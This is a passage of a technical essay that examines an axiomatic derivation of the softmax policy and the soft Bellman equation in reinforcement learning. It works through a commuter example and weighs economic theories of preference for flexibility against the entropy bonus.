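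Regularity is too strict for someone who is only breaking ties. Under regularity, removing an option can't lower the probability of choosing any other. If nobody chooses the removed option, the other probabilities already add up to 1, so they must all stay the same. The second commuter would violate regularity if she took the car 2/3 of the time when all three options were available but only half the time when the bus wasn't running, even though all her trips are equally good.

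Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) use a still weaker condition, the Stochastic Chernoff Axiom, which applies contraction consistency to the options that have some chance of being chosen. The second commuter satisfies it whatever odds she uses, so long as any option with some chance of being chosen keeps some chance when other options are removed from the menu. Anyone who maximises expected utility and is willing to take any of the best options satisfies it too. A rule about the size of the probabilities needs a further justification, because the value of the outcomes doesn't provide one when the options are tied.

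## How do axioms at choice nodes determine an agent's policy?

Expected utility gives an agent no reason to follow the softmax rule, so Pitis derives the rule from further axioms about choice nodes. The same axioms determine a choice node's value to the agent, which is higher than the average value of what she picks there.

### States, rewards and Q-values

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. In each state, the agent picks an action. The action earns a reward, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a choice rule that covers every state. A discount factor γ, usually below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

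The commuter's ordinary morning and strike morning are two states. Only differences in value matter under the softmax rule, so we can set the bus to 0, which makes the train worth 1 and the car 2. Suppose that the evening before, when she doesn't yet know about the strike, she can work late for an immediate reward of 0.5. To judge that action, she has to know what the next morning is worth.

The Q-value of an action adds its reward to the discounted value of whatever state comes next. Write R(s, a) for the reward of action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the next state is s′, and V(s′) for the value of being there. Then

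Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (sum of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) over all next states s′).

The ordinary Bellman equation sets V(s) equal to the highest Q-value in the state. Both of the commuter's mornings are then worth 2, because she will drive. With γ = 0.9, working late is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3.

The soft Bellman equation uses the log-sum value instead:

V(s) = (1/β) × log(sum of exp(β × Q(s, a)) over all actions a).

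At β = 1, the ordinary morning is worth log(e² + e + 1), or about 2.41, and the strike morning is worth log(e² + 1), or about 2.13. The strike has a probability of 1/10, so the average is 2.38, and working late is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.38 = 2.64. Both equations average over the strike in the same way and differ only in how they value the mornings, where the commuter chooses.

The log-sum value equals the average value of her choices under the softmax rule plus 1/β times their entropy, which is

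H = −(sum of p × log p over all options).

Entropy is zero for someone who always does the same thing and largest when every option is equally likely. On an ordinary morning the commuter's trips average 1.58 and their entropy is 0.83, for a total of 2.41.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) added this bonus, a multiple of entropy, to the reward that simulated robots were trained to maximise, so that the robots would explore more widely and learn several ways of doing a task. An agent trained like this randomises in its current state and also heads for states where it will be able to randomise later. The commuter would be indifferent between the two mornings under the ordinary equation, but under the soft one she prefers the morning without a strike by 0.28.

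### The bonus that Independence forbids

If the commuter's random choice on an ordinary morning is a lottery over three trips, VNM Independence implies that it is worth only its average, 1.58, so the extra 0.83 from the soft equation violates the axiom. Designers usually justify giving an agent numerical rewards to add up and average on the grounds that its preferences satisfy the VNM axioms. A designer who does this and also uses the soft equation relies on Independence to define the rewards, then violates it at every choice node.

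If she drops the bonus but keeps the softmax rule, an extra option can again make her worse off, since her trips average 1.58 on an ordinary morning and 1.76 during a strike. By the log-sum value, she is worse off without the train, as expected.

A designer who wants some bonus still needs a reason to choose entropy. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) describes a general family of decision processes in which any strongly convex function of the action probabilities can fill entropy's role. One alternative is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. At β = 1, a commuter who maximises her average plus this bonus takes the car 3/4 of the time, the train 1/4 and the bus never. If she gets a bicycle exactly as good as the train, the probabilities become 2/3 for the car and 1/6 each for the train and the bicycle, so the odds of car to train rise from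 3:1 to 4:1.

Pitis tested a family of such bonuses by simulation. He fixed the Q-values of two actions at 1 and 0, drew the values of the other actions at random 500 times, and measured how much the odds between the first two varied. The odds stayed constant only when the bonus was ordinary entropy.

### Plans without random choices

He resolves the conflict by limiting what Independence applies to. A base prospect is a starting state together with a deterministic plan, which fixes the agent's action after every possible history. "Drive if the trains are running, otherwise take the bus" is such a plan. Only the environment can make its results uncertain. The first axiom covers lotteries over these prospects, in which nature selects the plan before the agent starts.

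Axiom 1 (expected utility) requires that preferences over lotteries of base prospects satisfy the VNM axioms. There is then a function V such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher average V. V is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Axiom 2 is dynamic consistency. Write aΠ for the plan that takes action a first and then follows plan Π. For any two deterministic plans Π and Ω, the agent prefers (s, aΠ) to (s, aΩ) exactly when

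average of V(s′, Π) > average of V(s′, Ω),

where both averages run over the states s′ that may follow a. If the commuter would rather drive than take the train on the morning after working late, she must also prefer "work late, then drive" to "work late, then take the train" when she judges them the evening before.

Together these are meant to give a Bellman relation for deterministic plans:

V(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × (average of V(s′, Π)).

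*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives rewards and discounts from the agent's preferences. Judging plans before and after an action gives two utility functions. If both represent the same preferences over lotteries, the VNM theorem allows them to differ only by a constant shift and a positive scale factor. The shift is the reward and the scale factor is the discount. The assumptions so far don't require the discount to be the same for every action or to be below 1.

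The newer paper has a small gap here. In 2019 a policy could be random, so dynamic consistency covered mixtures of plans. In 2026 Pitis states it only for deterministic plans and writes that the old proof "applies unchanged". But that proof needs more than agreement on the order of the plans. Suppose three plans for tomorrow are worth 0, 1 and 4 to the commuter after she has worked late, but 0, 1 and 2 when she judges them beforehand. The order is the same, so she satisfies the axiom as stated, but no shift and scale factor will turn 0, 1 and 4 into 0, 1 and 2.

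The problem arises because she changes her mind about a coin toss between the best and worst plans. Beforehand she thinks it exactly as good as the middle plan, and afterwards she thinks it better. Requiring dynamic consistency for lotteries over plans rules out this change, and anyone who accepts the axiom for single plans would probably accept that requirement too. The paper appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026, and nobody seems to have published a reply yet.

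### The value that the first two axioms leave open

Axioms 1 and 2 apply to plans that settle in advance what the agent will do, so they don't determine the value of a morning on which the commuter will choose at random. This lets Pitis include the bonus in that value.

He then has to add an assumption. The Bellman relation so far covers only deterministic plans, and he extends it to next states where the agent will make a random choice. The environment's lottery between mornings is then worth

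0.9 × V(ordinary morning) + 0.1 × V(strike morning),

whatever the value of each morning turns out to be. This is in effect Independence for lotteries whose prizes are choice nodes. It is a natural extension, but it means that he does use Independence beyond deterministic plans. The only randomness he exempts is the agent's own.

The exemption applies because the commuter can depart from her habits, whereas the colleague whose employer tosses a coin cannot. Pitis assumes that this ability has value. At β = 1, the commuter's morning is worth 2.41, while the colleague's lottery over the same trips, with the same probabilities, is worth 1.58.

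### Four conditions on a choice node

The remaining axioms concern a single choice node. Here q(a) is the Q-value of action a, π(a) is the probability of choosing it, and V(B) is the value of the node when its menu is B. When only one action is left on the menu, the node's value is the Q-value of that action.

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Policy IIA | π(a) / π(b) depends only on q(a) − q(b) |
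| Value IIA | On any menu B with at least two actions, π(a) depends only on V(B) − V(B without a) |
| Policy monotonicity | If q(a) > q(b), then π(a) > π(b) |
| Value monotonicity | Raising the Q-value of any action never lowers the value of the node |

Pitis counts the two IIA conditions as parts of Axiom 3 and the two monotonicity conditions as parts of Axiom 4. "Depends only on" means that a single function must give the odds for every pair of actions, and a single function must link probability to lost value on every menu. He also applies the same rule in every state, so a difference of one unit produces the same odds when the commuter picks a train as when she picks a career.

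Policy IIA is stronger than Luce's axiom because it ties the odds to values, so it excludes the commuter's original weights of 6, 3 and 1. Pitis bases the condition on differences between values because VNM utility has no natural zero. Adding 10 to the value of every trip would change the ratios between the values but not the commuter's preferences.

Value IIA is his own addition, and he calls it a strong assumption. Combined with monotonicity, it implies that the agent loses the same amount of value when either of two equally probable actions is removed. The motivation is that, under Policy IIA, removing an action with probability p multiplies every other probability by 1/(1 − p), whatever the menu. Two removals with equal p therefore affect her choices equally, and Value IIA requires them to affect the value of the node equally.

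The condition rules out the ordinary average as the value of a choice node. Suppose all the trips are equally good. If the node's value is their average, removing one of two trips doesn't change that value, and neither does removing one of four. But the removed trip had a probability of 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second, so its probability can't depend only on the loss in value. An agent that accepts Value IIA has therefore rejected the valuation that Independence would give to its random choices.

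The ordinary Bellman equation comes closer to satisfying it. If one action is strictly best, the agent takes it with probability 1, and only removing that action would make the agent worse off. Policy monotonicity rules this agent out, as it did the commuter who always drives.

### Why the odds must be exponential

The first step of the proof uses only the two policy axioms. Let ψ(d) be the odds of one action over another that is worth d less. The odds of car to bus are the odds of car to train multiplied by the odds of train to bus. In general,

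ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂),

which mathematicians call Cauchy's multiplicative equation. If a difference of one unit gives odds of r to 1, then two units give r² and half a unit gives the square root of r. The same reasoning fixes ψ for every fraction. Policy monotonicity makes ψ increasing, which fixes it for the numbers in between too, so ψ(d) = r^d. Writing β for the logarithm of r gives

π(a) / π(b) = exp(β × (q(a) − q(b))),

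and the softmax rule follows because the probabilities must add up to 1. Better actions are more likely, so r is greater than 1 and β is positive.

At β = 1 the commuter's weights are e² for the car, e for the train and 1 for the bus, or about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

This step needs at least three actions. With only two, there is just one pair of odds, so almost any increasing function of the difference in value satisfies both policy axioms. For example, the odds of the better action over the worse one could be 1 + d, where d is the difference in value. That rule fails with three actions. Suppose the commuter values the car 1 more than the train and the train 1 more than the bus. She would take the car over the train by two to one and the train over the bus by two to one, so she would have to take the car over the bus by four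 to one. But the difference in value between the car and the bus is 2, so the rule gives three to one.

Pitis acknowledges that this argument is not new. Luce gave it in 1959 to justify a logarithmic scale of sensation, and credited Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick with the technical proof. The source of the values has changed, however. In the earlier *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis started from Luce's weights and defined an option's utility as a constant times the logarithm of its weight, which makes the softmax rule true by definition. He wrote there that "a clear justification would be of great value". In the 2026 paper the values come from preferences over deterministic plans, so the claim that they determine the odds is substantive.

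### What an option is worth

The softmax rule doesn't determine the value of a choice node. An agent could follow it and value each node by a formula called mellowmax, which replaces the sum of the exponentials with their mean. At β = 1, the commuter's ordinary morning would then be worth 1.31, or 1.62 if the bus stopped running. Her choices would look exactly like those of an agent that uses the log-sum value, but she would be glad to lose an option, and the value axioms rule out such an agent.

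To find the value the axioms allow, let f(p) be the value the agent loses when an action with probability p is removed. Value IIA and monotonicity ensure that the same nondecreasing function f applies to every menu.

Take two actions first. The node can be built by starting with action 1 and adding action 2, or the other way round, and its value must come out the same:

q(1) + f(π(2)) = q(2) + f(π(1)).

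The softmax rule turns the difference between the Q-values into a logarithm of odds. With p for the probability of action 1, this gives

f(p) − f(1 − p) = (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p)).

With three actions, start from action 1 and add the other two in either order. Before action 3 arrives, action 2 has a probability of π(2) / (1 − π(3)), because the odds don't change. Equating the two routes gives

f(π(2) / (1 − π(3))) + f(π(3)) = f(π(3) / (1 − π(2))) + f(π(2)).

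The function f(p) = −(1/β) × log(1 − p) satisfies both equations. For the commuter at β = 1, the two routes look like this:

| Order | Car alone | Gain from the second option | Gain from the third option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, train, bus | 2 | 0.3133 | 0.0943 | 2.4076 |
| Car, bus, train | 2 | 0.1269 | 0.2807 | 2.4076 |

It remains to show that no other function works. Let h(p) be the difference between f(p) and −(1/β) × log(1 − p). The logarithms cancel from both equations, which leaves

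h(p) = h(1 − p) and h(p / (1 − t)) + h(t) = h(t / (1 − p)) + h(p)

for all positive p and t that add up to less than 1.

The function h has no jumps. Since f never decreases, any jump in it would have to be upwards, but the symmetry of h would turn an upward jump at p into a downward one at 1 − p. The function h(p) also approaches 0 as p does, given a technical assumption in the paper. The paper treats a removed action as one whose Q-value falls without limit, and the assumption requires the node's value to approach a finite number as that Q-value falls.

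Suppose that h has a largest value M above zero, at some probability p₀. Setting t = p₀ and p = p₀ × (1 − p₀) in the second equation makes p / (1 − t) equal to p₀, so the left side is 2M. Neither term on the right can exceed M, so both must equal M. One of them is h(p₀ × (1 − p₀)), so h also equals M at this smaller probability. Repeating the argument from 0.5, for example, gives 0.25, then 0.1875, then about 0.152, and so on towards zero. But h approaches 0 as the probability approaches zero, so it can't equal M at all these probabilities. The same argument excludes a smallest value below zero, so h is zero everywhere.

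The third action is again necessary. With only two actions, one could add a small multiple of p × (1 − p) to f and still satisfy the first equation, so the node's value would not be unique.

### Where the entropy comes from

The value of a full menu follows from adding up the gains. The first action starts with a probability of 1. Each time another action arrives with probability p, it multiplies the first action's share by 1 − p and adds −(1/β) × log(1 − p) to the value of the node. By the time the menu is complete, the first action's share has fallen to π(1), so the total is

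V = q(1) − (1/β) × log π(1).

Under the softmax rule, this is the log-sum value. Any action could have come first, so the same formula holds for all of them. Taking the average over the agent's choices gives

V = (average Q-value) + (1/β) × H,

which contains the entropy bonus. Neither the axioms nor the proof mentioned entropy before this point.

One can check Value IIA in the example by removing each trip in turn. The full menu is worth 2.4076.

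| Trip removed | Its probability | Value of the rest | Loss | 1 − exp(−loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.665 | 1.3133 | 1.0943 | 0.665 |
| Train | 0.245 | 2.1269 | 0.2807 | 0.245 |
| Bus | 0.090 | 2.3133 | 0.0943 | 0.090 |

The bus is the worst option and she rarely takes it, but losing it still leaves her about 0.094 worse off. An expected-utility maximiser would lose nothing, because she would have driven anyway. Whether an agent has reason to care about such a loss depends on whether Value IIA is justified, and the proof only assumes that axiom.

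Pitis shows that a different condition could replace Value IIA, given his other assumptions. Under this condition, a small improvement in an action raises the node's value by the action's probability times the improvement. If the car becomes better by 0.01, the commuter's morning improves by about 0.0067, or by the full 0.01 for someone who always drives. This version is easier to grasp, but it assumes that a node's value changes smoothly. A third version assumes that the node's value is an average plus a separate term for each probability, as in a 2015 model by the economists Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki. They had already proved that a condition like Luce's singles out entropy among bonuses of that form. The new proof reaches entropy without assuming the form.

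The theorem also describes the softmax rule as the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all possible policies at a node, it gives the highest sum of average value and (1/β) × entropy:

| Policy at β = 1 | Average value | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Softmax | 1.58 | 0.83 | 2.41 |
| Each trip 1/3 of the time | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.10 |

An agent with this objective has no reason to regret its random choices, because it scores higher on the objective than an agent that always drives. However, its trips are worth 0.42 less on average.

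### From one node to a sequence

The last step puts the log-sum value into the Bellman relation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × (average over s′ of (1/β) × log(sum of exp(β × Q(s′, a′)) over all actions a′)).

This is the soft Bellman equation. If every discount factor is at most some number below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. One can find it by starting from any guess at the state values and repeatedly recalculating them. Each recalculation multiplies the largest error by at most that number, because the log-sum value never magnifies an error in the Q-values.

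Without discounting, the log-sum value gives each option the same probability whether the agent chooses in stages or all at once. Suppose the commuter again chooses first between the train and waiting, then between the car and the bus. Waiting is worth log(e² + 1), or 2.127, against 1 for the train. She therefore waits with probability 0.755 and then drives with probability 0.881, so her overall probability of driving is 0.665, the same as when she chooses among all three at once. If she valued waiting at the average value of her later choices, 1.76, she would drive only 60% of the time.

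The agreement holds only when there is no discount. Pitis asks whether his axioms for single nodes guarantee "dynamic IIA", under which the relative probability of two whole sequences of states and actions doesn't depend on which other sequences are available. He leaves the question open, but the commuter's staged choice is a counterexample for agents who discount. Let γ be 0.5 for the wait. With all three trips available, waiting is worth 1.06, and the odds of driving to taking the train are about 0.94 to 1. If the bus stops running, waiting is worth exactly 1 and those odds become even. The commuter satisfies Policy IIA at each node, yet losing the bus changes the odds between two sequences that don't involve it.

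Discount factors above 1 cause a more serious problem. They can arise with investments, where an action multiplies the importance of everything that follows. Pitis considers an agent that always faces the same two actions:

| Action | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 0.5 |
| Risky | −25 | 2 |

Always taking the safe action is optimal and has a value of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. A softmax agent can't fully avoid the risky action, because softmax gives every action a positive probability. When β is below about 0.38, the risky action gets so much weight that no finite value satisfies the soft Bellman equation.

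The 2019 paper's horizon continuity axiom removes this difficulty by requiring that, under any policy, the distant future eventually stops mattering. With finitely many states and a further technical condition, the soft equation then has exactly one solution for every positive β. But the axiom does this by excluding agents like the one in the example, rather than by assigning them a value at low β. For that agent, always taking the risky action would double the importance of the future at every step.

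### The parameter that no axiom fixes

The theorem guarantees that a positive β exists but does not determine its value, which has meaning only once the unit of reward is fixed. Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1 give the same probabilities as Q-values of 20, 10 and 0 at β = 0.1. An observer who sees the commuter choose the car over the bus by 7.4 to one can infer that β times the difference in value is 2, but cannot infer β itself.

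Only the product of β and the reward scale affects the agent's choices, so Pitis calls any claim about the right β "vacuous without fixing the reward scale". Haarnoja and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that their weight on entropy could be absorbed into the reward. Engineers who tune both β and the reward scale are therefore doing some of the work twice.

The axioms don't allow a rule that avoids the problem by being independent of the unit. If the unit made no difference, an advantage of any size would give the same odds, say c to 1. Car over train, train over bus and car over bus would all have odds of c, so c × c would equal c, and c would have to be 1. Better actions would then be no more likely than worse ones, which violates Policy monotonicity.

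Once the unit of reward is fixed, 1/β is how much reward one unit of entropy is worth to the agent. A commuter with β = 1 and one with β = 3 both satisfy every axiom, so a designer who accepts all the axioms still needs another reason to prefer one to the other.

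## Is being free to choose worth more than the outcomes?

Under Pitis's axioms with β = 1, the commuter's ordinary morning is worth 0.83 more than her colleague's lottery over the same trips. The two travel equally well, so this entropy bonus needs a separate justification.

Pitis argues that the agent should prefer the choice node because it preserves "the ability to deviate". If the commuter hears that the roads are icy, she can leave the car at home, while her colleague has to use whatever the employer sends. Similarly, an agent that keeps learning can act on its latest estimates at a choice node, but not in a lottery that someone else runs.

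The axioms imply more than this reason supports. Someone who can deviate can also choose not to, so she should like the choice node at least as much as the matching lottery. Pitis claims only this weak preference, which a bonus of zero would satisfy. A positive bonus requires that she might have some use for the ability to deviate, and a bonus of exactly 0.83 requires Value IIA.

### Keeping options open

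Pitis takes the idea that options can be worth more than a lottery from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Kreps studied people who pick a menu now and an option from it later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone. That can't happen if a person judges each menu by its best option on a fixed ranking. Kreps proved that she instead acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. In the form that the economist Sadowski gives, the value of menu A is

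V(A) = sum over states s of μ(s) × (highest u(x, s) among the options x in A),

where μ(s) is the probability that her tastes will be in state s, and u(x, s) is how good x is for her in that state.

Suppose the commuter is equally likely to wake up rested or tired:

| Trip | Value if rested | Value if tired |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | 0 |
| Train | 1 | 2 |

The car alone is worth 1.5 on average, and so is the train alone. With both available, she drives when rested and takes the train when tired, which is worth 2.5. Suppose a lottery assigns her colleague, who has the same tastes, the car half the time and the train half the time, regardless of sleep. The lottery is worth 1.5, even though both people use the car and the train equally often, because only her choices match how she feels.

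This is a good reason to value a choice node above a lottery, and it doesn't conflict with VNM Independence, because the commuter gets better trips. But it doesn't justify the entropy bonus. In Pitis's model, the Q-values are already fixed when the commuter reaches the node, so she has nothing more to learn about her trips. If the car is worth 2, the train 1 and the bus 0, a person of the kind Kreps describes would drive, and her morning would be worth 2.

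Such a person also doesn't choose at random. In a model by Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, the agent knows her current utility and an outside analyst doesn't, so her choices look random to the analyst but are deterministic from her own point of view. Models like this support the value of being able to choose, but not of randomising.

The premise is more promising when it concerns things the agent can't foresee. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, attributes a preference for larger menus to uncertainty about future preferences that reflects unforeseen contingencies. A designer whose agent has an incomplete model of the world could justify leaving it extra options on these grounds. But the extra value placed on options should then depend on how much the agent may still discover, whereas the entropy bonus depends only on β and the Q-values.

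### Availability for its own sake

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, connect a person's preferences between menus with her later random choices from them. They use two conditions:

1. If adding an option makes a menu strictly better, she must sometimes choose that option.
2. If she sometimes chooses an added option, and not merely to break a tie, then adding it must make the menu strictly better.

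Someone who insists on a restaurant that serves both steak and salad, but always orders steak, violates the first condition. Ahn and Sarver prove that, given standard models of each stage, a person satisfies both conditions exactly when she correctly anticipates her future tastes. On their account, extra options are valuable only because they can lead to better choices, and "availability per se is not desirable".

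The softmax agent meets the first condition trivially, because it chooses every option some of the time. Ahn and Sarver point out that a person may toss a coin to choose between two identical objects, yet lose nothing if one of them disappears. For the softmax agent, however, losing one lowers the log-sum value.

Some evidence suggests that people value flexibility in the way Ahn and Sarver describe. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Dean and McNeill (2014) let subjects choose between menus of work contracts and then decide how hard to work. They found that 48% of subjects strictly preferred flexibility, and that Ahn and Sarver's model described the relation between the two choices well.

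One can instead treat freedom as a good in itself. In *Welfare, Benefit and Freedom of Choice*, a chapter on transport planning, Erlander (2010) measures "freedom of choice" by the entropy of observed choices. Subtracting expected cost from this entropy gives a measure of welfare with the log-sum form. This at least explains why the bonus could be positive when nobody learns anything. But entropy is an odd measure of freedom. It implies that a commuter who drives every day has no freedom of choice, even if she could take the train or the bus tomorrow.

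### Agents who want shorter menus

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, show that an agent can follow the softmax rule and still dislike having more options. They set β to 1 and give a menu of n options the value

(log-sum value) − κ × log n,

where κ measures the agent's aversion to choice. At a single node, κ has no effect on the agent's choice probabilities. It matters only when she chooses between menus:

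| κ | Car, train and bus | Car and train | Car only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.41 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.62 | 2.00 |

With κ = 0, the agent has Pitis's valuation and wants every added option. In general, she wants to add an option to a menu of n options only if she would then choose it with probability above 1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ. At κ = 1, she therefore wants a second option only if it is better than the first, and an equally good one leaves the menu's value unchanged.

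Fudenberg and Strzalecki suggest that such an agent may be avoiding the effort of considering each option, or the risk of choosing a bad one by accident. They write that they would sometimes prefer a menu with one great option to one that also has several awful options. They also apply the model to magazine subscriptions. Leaving price aside, a reader who would skip one issue in five when buying them singly is more likely than not to subscribe if her κ is above about 0.32. Subscribing means she can't skip an issue, but she no longer has to decide whether to buy each one.

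Pitis excludes every κ above zero through Value monotonicity, which he presents as the design principle that options have non-negative value. Whether the principle suits an agent depends on why the agent chooses at random. With all three trips available, the commuter takes the bus 9% of the time. A designer has reason to remove the bus from her options if those bus trips are mistakes, but should keep it if she values being able to take it. She behaves the same way at the node in both cases, so observing her choices there can't show which case applies.

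Timing gives another reason to doubt that the bonus captures flexibility. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that an agent with κ = 0 who discounts the future prefers to make a decision early, even if its outcome comes later. Suppose the commuter can fix tomorrow's trip this evening or wait until morning, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| When she decides | Average discounted value of her trip | Value including the entropy bonus |
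|---|---|---|
| This evening | 1.38 | 2.25 |
| Tomorrow morning | 1.42 | 2.17 |

She prefers to decide this evening because she gets the bonus sooner, even though her trip will be slightly worse. Someone who valued flexibility for Kreps's reason would rather wait, in case they woke up tired.

### One decision or two

The best argument for the log-sum value is that it keeps the commuter's probabilities the same when she splits a decision in two without discounting, as we saw in her staged choice. If nothing happens between the two steps, it would be strange for the split to change how often she drives. This argument doesn't depend on freedom being valuable.

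No other value has this property. Say she first decides whether to drive and, if not, chooses between the train and the bus. She follows the softmax rule at both nodes, and W is the value she assigns to the second choice. In two steps, her probability of driving is

exp(2β) / (exp(2β) + exp(βW)).

In a single step, it is exp(2β) / (exp(2β) + exp(β) + 1). The two are equal only if exp(βW) = exp(β) + 1, which gives

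W = (1/β) × log(exp(β) + 1).

That is the log-sum value of the smaller menu. The same calculation works for any options, so an agent that uses softmax everywhere and is indifferent to how its decisions are split must use the log-sum value. This result does not require Value IIA.

Other valuations make the commuter's behaviour depend on the split. At β = 1, her overall probability of driving would be:

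| First choice | Log-sum value | Average value | Value of best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, or {train, bus} | 0.665 | 0.781 | 0.731 |
| Train, or {car, bus} | 0.665 | 0.600 | 0.644 |
| Bus, or {car, train} | 0.665 | 0.621 | 0.644 |

This is a serious concern for designers. A robot can pick a target in one action, or pick a direction and then a distance, and the programmer may have chosen one of these designs for convenience. With the average value, the programmer's choice alone could move a probability from 0.60 to 0.78.

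However, the argument holds only if the agent receives no reward, learns nothing and applies no discount between the nodes, and uses the same β at both. Suppose a discount factor of 0.9 applies to the train and the bus. If the commuter chooses from a single menu, with each trip discounted separately, the probability of taking the car is 0.681. If the commuter first decides whether to drive, the discount also shrinks the bonus for choosing between train and bus, and the probability rises to 0.694.

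The argument also assumes the softmax rule. A commuter who always takes the best option will drive no matter how the decision is split, so wanting to avoid such effects is no reason to choose at random.

The log-sum value also depends on the number of options. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2017), in *On path independent stochastic choice*, relate Luce's rule to path independence, a condition that the economist Charles Plott made famous. It requires that what a person picks from two menus combined depend only on what she would pick from each. Earlier work had shown that no continuous rule for average choices can meet this condition. Luce's rule meets a weaker one, under which the average choice from two separate menus combined lies between the averages from each. How close it is to each average depends on the number of options in each menu and their weights.

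Fudenberg and Strzalecki state a similar condition for choices between menus. An agent with κ = 0 prefers menu A to menu B for tomorrow exactly when she would be more likely to choose something from A than from B if all their options were on one menu. This requires more than foreseeing her own choices, although they remark that it might seem not to. Suppose the commuter can choose between the car, worth 2, and ten identical buses, worth 0 each. At β = 1 she would take one of the buses 57.5% of the time, so she must prefer a morning with only the ten buses, worth log 10 = 2.30, to a morning with only the car. For κ = 1 the corresponding condition compares the average probability per option, and she prefers the car.

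### Paying for a useless copy

The same problem arises with a single extra option. If the commuter has only a car, worth q, her morning is worth q. A second, identical car raises this to

(1/β) × log(2 × exp(βq)) = q + (log 2)/β.

At β = 1 she would give up as much as 0.69 for the second car, more than two-thirds of the difference between driving and taking the train. With n identical cars the bonus is (log n)/β, which grows without limit as n increases.

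Pitis's reason for valuing choice doesn't apply here. The commuter can change her plan and take the other car, but she gains nothing by it, whatever she learns about the roads. Copies also distort how often a softmax agent takes each kind of action, but the lack of any gain would be an objection even if that distortion did no harm.

If a designer merged identical actions before applying the axioms, the result would violate Value monotonicity. A second car worth 0.01 less than the first would add about 0.69 to the value of the morning, but an equally good one would add nothing, so improving the second car by 0.01 would make the commuter worse off.

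Value IIA, which Pitis defends on the grounds that removing equally probable options affects choice equally, is responsible for the bonus in these cases. Here are two menus at β = 1 where the removed car has a probability of 1/2:

| Menu | Fall in average value without the car | Fall in log-sum value |
|---|---|---|
| A car and an identical car, each worth 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A car worth 0.69, a train and a bus worth 0 each | 0.35 | 0.69 |

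In both cases, removing the car doubles the probability of each remaining option. But the first commuter still has an equally good car, while the second is left with only worse trips. Anyone who judges menus by the trips the commuters end up taking therefore has a reason to treat the two losses differently, and so to reject Value IIA.

Marginal consistency, Pitis's name for the condition on small improvements that could replace Value IIA, is more appealing. Without some condition of this kind, improving an option can do harm. If the bus improves by 0.01, the commuter takes it slightly more often, and the average value of her trips falls by about 0.0005. Under marginal consistency, the node's value instead rises by 0.0009.

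But marginal consistency fits an agent whose probabilities are already optimal for its objective, so that shifting them slightly would gain it nothing. If the commuter takes the bus by mistake, taking it more often is a loss, and the node should lose value. The condition therefore assumes that her random choices aren't mistakes, which is much of what the argument needed to show.

### What randomness costs over time

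Pitis's result that the agent's actual return never falls as β rises has a short proof. Write J for an agent's expected return over a whole task and E for its total discounted entropy. An agent with parameter β maximises J + E/β. Compare an agent with β = 3 to one with β = 1, marked by subscripts. Each does at least as well as the other by its own objective:

J₃ + E₃/3 ≥ J₁ + E₁/3 and J₁ + E₁ ≥ J₃ + E₃.

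Adding the two inequalities shows that E₁ ≥ E₃. The first inequality then gives J₃ − J₁ ≥ (E₁ − E₃)/3 ≥ 0. The same steps work for any two values of β.

A similar comparison limits the loss. With |A| actions, entropy is never more than log |A|, so the bonus at one step is at most log |A| / β. If no discount factor exceeds γ, the bonuses over the whole task add up to at most

log |A| / (β × (1 − γ)).

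A softmax agent gives up return only to gain bonus, so its return can't fall short of the best possible by more than this amount. If the commuter faces the same ordinary morning forever, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the limit is about 11. Always driving would give her a return of 20, and she actually loses about 4.2 of that.

These results apply to an agent that knows its task completely and has finished solving it. If the bonus is worth having for such an agent, the reason must be something other than reward.

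The cost is more than a bounded loss in Pitis's example of the safe action (reward 10, discount factor 0.5) and the risky one (−25 and 2). A short calculation gives the threshold for β there. If V solves the soft Bellman equation, the agent takes the safe action with probability exp(β × (10 − V/2)) and the risky one with probability exp(β × (V − 25)). These must add up to 1. As V rises, the first falls and the second grows, and the smallest total they can reach is

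(27/4)^(1/3) × exp(−5β/3).

This is above 1 whenever β is below (1/5) × log(27/4), or about 0.382, so no finite V will do.

Just above the threshold, the equation can make a policy look better than always playing safe when it actually earns less. At β = 0.5, the solution near the safe policy is V = 20.4, but the agent takes the risky action about 10% of the time and its actual return is only about 18.5. It could earn 20 by always playing safe.

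Pitis's remedy, the horizon continuity axiom, excludes this agent because its average discount factor would reach 1 if it took the risky action a third of the time. A designer who doesn't adopt the axiom has to keep β high enough for the equation to have a solution.

### Noisy estimates

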